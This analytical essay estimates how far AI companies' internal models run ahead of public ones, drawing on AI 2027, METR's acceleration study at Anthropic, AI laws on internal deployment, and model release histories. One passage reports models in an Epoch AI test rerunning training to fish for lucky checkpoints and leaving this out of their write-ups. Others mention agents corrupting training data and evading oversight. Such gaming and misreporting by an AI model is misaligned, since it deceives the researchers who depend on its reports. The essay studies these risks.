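Shareholders can still lower the share price by selling, which would matter most when the company next needed to issue shares. Under the budget above, Anthropic could avoid issuing shares for a year or more if it limited its research growth to what it could afford. OpenAI, which Parekh expects to go public in 2027, doesn't yet know how the stock market would value its research.

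## What must rivals and governments do for the gap to widen?

A company can't create a wide gap alone, because competitors may sell the public a model nearly as good as its best internal one. For the gap to grow as wide as it does in *AI 2027*, those competitors must either fall behind or keep their own best models internal. Governments need not do anything. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union put some duties on companies that use powerful models internally, but don't require companies to release them.

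### The limit that rivals set

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts a better model on sale when competitors catch up with its public product. Suppose a leading company always keeps its product slightly ahead of its rivals' best public model. Whatever it holds back must then lie between that level and its own best internal model, so

capability gap ≤ the leader's lead over what its rivals have released.

This lead has two parts. Let r be the number of months by which a rival's best internal model trails the leader's, and let h be the number of months the rival holds a model before releasing it. The rival's public model was its best internal one h months ago, and the leader had reached the same level r months before that. The leader's release lag is therefore at most r + h. With m for the overall pace of progress,

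capability gap ≤ m × (r + h).

If a rival is one month behind and holds its models for two months before release, the leader's lag can't exceed three months. If progress runs at twice the ordinary pace, the gap could then reach six months of ordinary progress.

When there are several rivals, the one with the lowest total of r and h limits the gap, and it may not be the leader's closest competitor. A company that is six months behind but sells every model immediately limits the gap more than a company that is one month behind but holds its models for a year. Even if the leader stops releasing anything, customers can buy the rival's model and be no more than r + h months behind.

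The July 2027 release in *AI 2027* fits this limit. American rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so r + h is slightly more than six months. The rivals might be six months behind and release immediately, or three months behind and hold their models for three months. With the earlier multipliers for the first half of 2027, OpenBrain could keep a gap of a little over 20 months of ordinary progress and still have the best product.

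OpenBrain releases more than it has to, since Agent-3-mini is far better than anything its rivals sell. If Agent-3-mini was as good as the first version of Agent-3, from March, the gap on release day was about 13.5 months of progress, which OpenBrain made in April, May and June.

By October the limit hardly constrains OpenBrain. *AI 2027* describes no further releases by rivals after July. If there were none, OpenBrain's lead over rivals' public models grew by only three calendar months, but the limit rose from 20 to about 68 months of ordinary progress. The gap estimated earlier for the start of October is 48 months, well below that limit.

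### When rivals withhold too

The limit depends on h, which the rivals choose. If they all keep their best models for research, h grows by a month every month, and the limit rises with it. Scott Alexander expects something like this in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he writes that AI companies probably won't release many new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up.

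Rival companies could reach this outcome without any agreement. A company that releases a model loses something by helping its rivals, but it loses less if a rival already sells a similar model. Suppose, for illustration, that two equal companies would each gain $30 billion a year from having their best model on sale. The first to release loses $40 billion by helping its rival, while the second loses $10 billion.

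| Yearly result of releasing, compared with withholding | Calculation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rival withholds its best model | $30 billion − $40 billion = −$10 billion | Withhold |
| The rival releases its best model | $30 billion − $10 billion = +$20 billion | Release |

Each company does best by copying the other. The same two companies, with the same finances, could therefore both withhold or both release, depending on whether they expect secrecy or competition.

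Withholding is the more fragile of the two, because one company's release can end it. If each company independently had a 90 percent chance of withholding for a year, the chance that all of them would do so would be 73 percent with three companies and 35 percent with ten. A company with little hope of winning the research race is the most likely to release its model, since it needs the revenue and has less of a lead to protect.

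### How large are the leads?

The leading American companies are close in capability. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in spring 2026 scored between 155 and 159, a spread of about two months at the recent rate of progress. Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on December 3 the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for hacking, of six to seven months.

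These figures exclude unreleased models. If the best closed models spend two months inside their companies before release, Kimi is about five months behind the internal frontier instead of three. The table uses the five-month figure and two hypothetical rivals to show what leads of this size make possible.

| Rival that sets the limit | r + h in months | Largest gap at m = 2 | Largest gap at m = 5 |
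|---|---|---|---|
| One month behind, holds models for two months | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Open-weight developer, five months behind, releases at once | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| One month behind, holds models for a year | 13 | 26 | 65 |

At the current pace, the public should be less than a year of ordinary progress behind as long as either a close competitor or a good open-weight developer keeps releasing models. If every closed company stopped releasing them, the second row would apply at first. The gap would probably widen with time, because some open-weight developers distil the closed models that companies sell and would have no newer ones to distil.

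Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of its hacking ability when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos of carrying out a cyberattack, or only slightly worse. OpenBrain would have responded at once, but Anthropic did not release a public model of the same class until June. In the meantime, its lead in hacking was much smaller than its decision to withhold Mythos might have suggested.

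### Can companies keep their methods secret?

A company can announce a model publicly and still have a gap between its internal and public capability, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos but sold it to very few customers. To stay ahead of rivals, though, it needs to keep its methods secret, because a rival that learns them will catch up faster.

*AI 2027* suggests how hard it would be to keep research secret. Many of the secrets at the fictional company OpenBrain are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. A government contract then requires everyone working on the models to get a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers, the last because they might become whistleblowers. Even so, one spy keeps passing secrets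 to Beijing until the government wiretaps the staff.

Model weights are harder to steal, but a single theft gives the thief the whole model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of Agent-2's weights from each of some 25 servers in less than two hours. OpenBrain later shuts most of its fast external connections, after which a similar theft would take more than three months. According to the scenario's footnotes, OpenBrain's security team still mostly can't impose measures that would slow research.

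The more people use a model, the more it helps research and the harder it is to hide. About 250 people know Agent-2's full abilities. If each had a one in 500 chance of talking to a journalist in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 39 percent. If all of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 employees knew, it would be over 99 percent. Parekh recounts a similar case in November 2026, when more than two dozen people told Axios about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models.

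These breaches affect the gap in different ways. An employee who moves to a competitor takes ideas along, which reduces r and helps customers if the competitor sells its models. A thief usually has no reason to sell what it stole. DeepCent uses Agent-2 for its own research, so the theft brings China close to OpenBrain but gives the public no access to the model. A leak to a newspaper doesn't give anyone access either, but it can lead voters and legislators to demand action.

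### What the law requires for internal models

Most AI regulation began with products, so the main duties start when a company sells something. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the newest laws also cover models that only the developer uses. It looks at California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later; and the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

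| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it does not define "extensively", a key term | Same wording, for models with some connection to New York | Probably, but untested |
| What do regulators receive about internal models? | Confidential quarterly risk summaries | Confidential quarterly risk summaries | Mainly a high-level description of safety procedures |
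| Who decides when a model has changed enough for a new disclosure or assessment? | The company | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Required at any stage of a model's life |

The California and New York laws are nearly identical. Both require a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. But large developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". California's law also protects whistleblowers who work on serious safety risks. New York's does not, but it requires developers to register, so regulators know which companies to watch.

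European law is less explicit. The AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use", but it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, and that most internal models would fall under the Act. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides and considers the question open. A company that used its best model only in American offices could also argue that the Act did not apply. In *AI 2027*, the EU knows little about OpenBrain's best models because the company hasn't deployed them there.

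Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these laws, including unclear scope, as with the word "extensively". Another is that companies assess models at fixed points, while internal models change all the time. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system might be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it has nothing to report until the next quarterly summary. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* gets new weights every day, so it would be very hard to regulate under such rules.

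The third gap is in what regulators can find out. When a company sells a model, users, researchers and competitors discover what it can do. Outsiders can't learn about an internal model this way, and the state laws require only summaries, with no independent way to check them. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights. But officials would first need to know the model existed, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would not affect a company that never released it.

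These laws have little effect on the gap and may even widen it. A company that releases a model has to publish a report about it, while one that keeps it internal sends a confidential summary. Having to publish a report is unlikely to stop a company from selling a model worth billions of dollars, but it is a burden the company can avoid by keeping the model internal.

Outside evaluators could fill part of the information gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would place independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company with roughly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. He also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weaker national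 one, the quarterly summaries might disappear.

### A waiting period before research use

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any new model with "significantly greater capabilities" could be used for research. He wants to stop AI systems from building their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has committed itself to a 14-day version as an experiment.

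Research would not stop during this time, because staff could keep using the previous model. The company would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given it. If the wait lasts w days, the old model allows a pace of m₁ and the new one a pace of m₂, the time lost is roughly

w × (1 − m₁ / m₂).

A 75-day wait delays the company by 15 days if the new model would have raised the pace of research from 2 to 2.5, and by about 38 days if it would have raised it from 5 to 10. So the rule has more effect when each new model speeds up research more, which is also when people most need the time. The delays add up over successive models.

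The AI Futures Project estimated the total with a much more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these medians, which Lifland calls highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
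| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer period generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume the company keeps the rule throughout rapid progress, which is more than Anthropic has promised. Lifland welcomes both measures but wants a longer wait. He thinks that making superintelligence very safe would require many years of slower progress, and that the United States' lead over China is far too short to allow that without an international agreement.

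A waiting period would narrow the gap mainly by reducing m. It would not directly shorten the release lag, and it could discourage a release because a foreign competitor could buy the new model and use it for research immediately, while the company that made it had to wait.

### Patel's amendment

Patel would start the waiting period on the day the model becomes public. Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 1 and needs two months to prepare it for customers. With a 90-day wait, the company could use the model for research from the beginning of April under Amodei's rule. Under Patel's, it would have to wait until the end of May, and it could never use a model to help build a successor without releasing it first.

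Patel wants companies to take the time to build safeguards against misuse before they release a model. Public models could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up. He hopes the rule would show the public and governments how good AI has become, expose faults in a model's behaviour before that model shapes the next one, and stop the leading company from gathering too much power.

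Patel's main argument is that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust them enough to let the model design more powerful AI. He compares such a company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. He says the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before automating research. Monitors that miss a customer building a bioweapon would also miss a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data. AdamYedidia summarises the idea as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

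This argument is persuasive for a model that its developer can't reliably control, but less so for a model that does what people ask, because the danger then depends on who is asking. Kwon and Casper point out that a company's internal users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. A model that would help one customer in ten million to make a biological weapon could be unfit for public release and still fairly safe in the hands of a few hundred vetted researchers. The company can also check its own agents more slowly and thoroughly than it could check every customer's conversation. But Kwon and Casper also note that internal models often have weaker safeguards and can do things no customer's model can, such as start training runs. Patel is right that internal use can be more dangerous than public release, but a company may meet the safety standard for one and not the other.

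The amendment would also discourage caution. Under Amodei's rule, a company can test its model and build safeguards while it waits, so up to 90 days of this work doesn't delay its research. Under Patel's, each extra day of testing before release delays research use of the model by a day. A company in a close race would be tempted to release with weaker safeguards to start the waiting period sooner. Regulators could set minimum standards for a release, but they would then need to judge those standards well.

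Competitors the law doesn't cover are another difficulty. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model is 93 days behind the public frontier. A Chinese company might therefore match the American company's new model at about the time the American company could start using it for research. Refusing to help with AI research would not prevent this, since the Chinese company would use its own model. The American company would still have its earlier models and probably more chips, so it wouldn't necessarily lose its lead, but it would lose much of the benefit of having trained the new model first.

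It is also unclear what would count as releasing the model. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, its public counterpart, was also available. If releasing a related model is enough, OpenBrain could release Agent-3-mini and keep using the stronger Agent-3. If the public version refuses to do AI research, as Patel allows, customers would still lack the ability that matters most for building the next model. A company that updates its model every day could also argue that no single update was a new model, unless the law counted the changes together and someone inside the company checked.

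## Does internal use of AI speed up research enough to widen the gap?

Forecasts like *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up research at the company that uses it. Without a speed-up, a constant delay between building a model and releasing it produces a constant capability gap, and the gap could widen only if the company kept lengthening the delay.

The speed-up is also much of the reason a company would keep a model secret. Withholding a model stops rivals from using it in their own research, but if the model barely speeds up research, the company gives up sales for little advantage over rivals.

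In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This was an executive's impression, but METR was already collecting data at Anthropic on the same question.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks ending on October 29. The team interviewed around 15 people there and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual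 requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection that AI has no interval scale, so how sharply a trend bends depends on the scale used.

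The estimate also depends on which models are included, and falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on evidence the team could not publish, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

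Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the newer internal models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Because of the capability gap, anyone relying on public models misses some of the acceleration that widens it.

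### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

METR calls the 80 percent substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa describes one researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help.

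AI still speeds up research mostly by assisting researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Some of the help comes from models that customers can buy, so Anthropic would keep part of the speed-up even if it released all its models.

METR could not publish the evidence readers would need to check its estimate of AI's share. Bot Mutiny lists the main redactions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the question, because METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's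 work.

An earlier episode shows how much access to unpublished information can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

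Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### From short tasks to whole projects

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for work on the code that serves finished models.

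Suppose a researcher did only tasks of this length, spent no time on those the agents completed successfully, and redid the failures by hand. At a 23 percent success rate, the work would take 77 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.3 times. At 46 percent, the speed-up would be 1.85 times. Checking the agents' work would reduce the speed-up, but agents can also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The success rate may also be misleading, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may try harder ones as the agents improve.

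OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than list price, but it could sell at least some of the computing power they use to customers, so it evidently thinks the help is worth a lot.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test run by Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Researchers had recently published the technique, but neither model had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

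GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. After adjusting for training time and leaving out improvements that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its own out of its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, yet they didn't fully match its result either. Since they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves, they must have had trouble carrying it out.

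Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

### Why the results differ

AI needs much less ability to speed up research than to do it independently. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will complete all ten without a mistake only about 11 percent of the time. But a researcher who can spot and fix the two steps that fail on average may still avoid most of the work. OpenAI's task figures and METR's estimate include this kind of cooperation, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues had the agents work alone.

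If the misleading write-ups mean researchers have to check every result in detail, the agents save less time on both kinds of work. This is less of a problem when a task has a clear answer, such as whether a training run has crashed, than when someone has to judge whether an idea is new.

Part of the contrast may also come from the capability gap itself, because Epoch AI tested public models while Anthropic's staff had stronger internal ones. Differences in computing power probably contributed too, since 3,000 chip-hours is very little for a leading AI company.

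METR's figure is also limited to progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that AI companies can most easily train models to do. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on those tasks while their ability to invent methods improves much more slowly. The capability gap would then have widened a great deal for coding but less for original research.

### Does a shortage of chips cancel the speed-up?

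In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, overall progress could be only twice as fast, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and AI doesn't give them 12 times as many.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. With computing power for experiments on its usual path, the speed of algorithmic progress in this model rises with the square root of labour:

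algorithmic multiplier = √(labour speed-up).

Labour that is 12 times as productive would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. In the same model, if algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the required speedup may currently be around tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

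Chips could be a tighter limit than this. Erdil and Barnett borrowed an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which makes labour a poorer replacement for experiments. The table applies both assumptions to the staff's estimate of 12. It shows the overall pace if algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and if they supply 80 percent.

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall pace if algorithms supply 50% | Overall pace if algorithms supply 80% | Highest possible multiplier |
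|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cotra's model) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |

All four results for the overall pace fall within the range METR would have found unsurprising, so we can't use today's data to choose between the two assumptions. The choice matters more for the future. At an elasticity of 0.7, the multiplier could not exceed about 5 without more chips or better use of them, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts a multiplier of 10 in June 2027.

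In December 2026, Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he also wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He said Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than most outsiders had estimated. A company can train its final models with relatively little computing power and still need many chips to discover the methods that make this possible.

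Choosing better experiments is one way around the limit. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

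If a company's experiments became 2.3 times as informative, the limit of 5 would rise to almost 12. That is a lot to infer from eight tasks, especially as an AI company's own researchers may choose experiments better than recruited experts do. Choosing small experiments well also helps less if the important questions require very large ones. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

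### Is Anthropic ahead of AI 2027?

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of about 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Those figures cover only algorithmic progress, while METR's estimate covers overall progress. The table converts between the two and attributes 80 percent of the speed-up in each row to AI.

| Overall pace at Anthropic | Pace due to AI alone | Multiplier if algorithms supply 50% | Multiplier if algorithms supply 80% |
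|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If algorithms supply half of progress, as the scenario assumes, the middle estimate puts Anthropic between where OpenBrain is in late 2026 and where it is in January 2027. Mowshowitz says the measured pace is several months ahead of the scenario. That is about right if AI caused the whole doubling, which would make the multiplier 3.

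Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated recent progress favours the last column, where the middle estimate equals OpenBrain's late-2026 multiplier. But how fast customers fall behind depends on the overall pace of progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier of 2 gives an overall pace of only 1.5, compared with Anthropic's roughly 1.8 from AI alone and 2 from all causes. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is correct, Anthropic is behind the scenario on both measures.

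The comparison is inexact because METR compares Anthropic with its own past, while *AI 2027* compares a company that has AI with the same company at the same moment without the newer models. If new ideas have become harder to find since 2024, researchers without those models would make slower progress now than they did then, and the true multiplier would be higher than the table suggests.

Many informed people expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

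### What a fixed lag means now

If progress doubles in pace and a company keeps its release lag at three months, its customers are behind by the equivalent of six months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of three. With METR's low and high figures, the gap would be 3.9 or 9 months. In the middle case, where the pace doubles, AI accounts for about 2.4 of the three extra months, and the company would have to cut its release lag to about six weeks to bring the gap back to three months.

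That widens the gap, but much less than in *AI 2027*, where customers are 20 months behind by the end of June 2027. At today's pace, a six-month lag like OpenBrain's would put customers 12 months behind. A 20-month gap would require an average pace of 3.3, which means a multiplier of about 5.7 if algorithms supply half of progress.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case even a short lag would soon leave the public very far behind. If experiments limit research as much as an elasticity of 0.7 implies, and companies don't get much better at choosing them, the overall pace would level off at three to four times the ordinary rate. A three-month lag would then leave the public at most about 13 months behind.

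## How long have companies held models before releasing them?

AI companies have taken about one to nine months to offer the few models with usable dates to the public, and the wait does not seem to have grown. The evidence is limited, since the start of internal use is known only for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | End of training | First internal use | Announced | Limited release | Public release |
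|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | About September 2022 | March 14, 2023 | February 2023, inside Microsoft's Bing | March 14, 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024, version unclear | Unknown | June 20, 2024 | Unknown | June 20, 2024; new version October 22 |
| o3 | Unknown | Unknown | December 20, 2024 | February 2025, inside a research tool | April 16, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | During late training, date unknown | February 2026 | Unknown | February 2026 |
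| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None; Fable 5 is the nearest equivalent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unknown | Before release, date unknown | April 2026 | Unknown | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Before release, date unknown | April 2026 | Unknown | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Before release, date unknown | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) |
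| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown; in testing by August 6, 2026 | August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | From September 4, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Before release, date unknown | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 (Mythos 5.2) | November 9, 2026 (Fable 5.2) |

Pistillo quotes passages showing that company staff used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release. The passages come from the models' system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, and none includes a date.

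### From GPT-4 to the olympiad model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after about six months of internal use. Some people outside the company had already used it unknowingly through Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which opened to a limited group in February 2023. Microsoft revealed on the day of GPT-4's launch that the chatbot was running on the model.

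The estimates of how long Anthropic held Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, two to five months or six to nine months depending on the version, could be too high. If Amodei was dating only the first stage of training, Anthropic's staff had a usable model for less time.

In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year, but it never did. That December, SemiAnalysis reported that the model was finished and worked well. By its account, Anthropic found it more economical to use Opus to generate training data for Sonnet and grade Sonnet's answers, which improved Sonnet without making it much more expensive to run. Amodei contradicted this a month later, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. He may have meant only the first version of 3.5 Sonnet, so both accounts could be true. If SemiAnalysis was right,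 Anthropic withheld its best model because of cost and its use in research, without claiming it was dangerous.

OpenAI showed test results for o3, a model trained to reason at length, on December 20, 2024. It invited outside safety researchers to test the model, then released the smaller o3-mini on January 31, 2025. In February it put a version of o3 inside a tool called deep research, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. That month it also said it would not sell o3 separately, but it released the model on April 16, 117 days after the announcement. ARC Prize, which had tested the December model on its reasoning puzzles, reported that the released model was a different one and scored lower.

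The holding period for OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model is even harder to determine. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved enough problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad to earn a gold medal, and that it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for many months. AI Frontiers used the case as its leading example of a hidden frontier, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August but kept the model that was stronger at mathematics internal.

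The olympiad model's abilities seem to have reached customers through later models with other names, so there is no clear release date. They arrived by September 2026 at the latest, since OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The wait was therefore under 14 months, and probably much shorter. Customers also had an alternative from November 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that it said had reached gold-medal level on the same olympiad problems.

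### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and gave selected partners access to the model six weeks later, on April 7. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours before the internal release checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and their terms allow them to use it only for cybersecurity. It withheld the model from everyone else largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, did not require this. It judged catastrophic risk to be low, and thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would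 stay low even after a general release. Because Anthropic based the decision on its own judgment about hacking, outsiders had no published rule to check it against.

On June 9 Anthropic launched one new model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a customer asks Fable 5 about a blocked subject, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5.

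| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Underlying model | An earlier model | Same as Fable 5 | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Who can use it | Selected partners | Selected partners | Anyone |
| Hacking ability | Slightly below Mythos 5 | Highest of the three | About the same as Opus 4.8 |
| Price of output | Over $100 | $50 | $50 |

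The public's wait for a model as good as Mythos Preview therefore depends on the task. Fable 5 matched it for most work and came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The public was still waiting for a model as good at hacking in early December, more than nine months after that first use, because Anthropic offered full hacking abilities only to organisations it had vetted.

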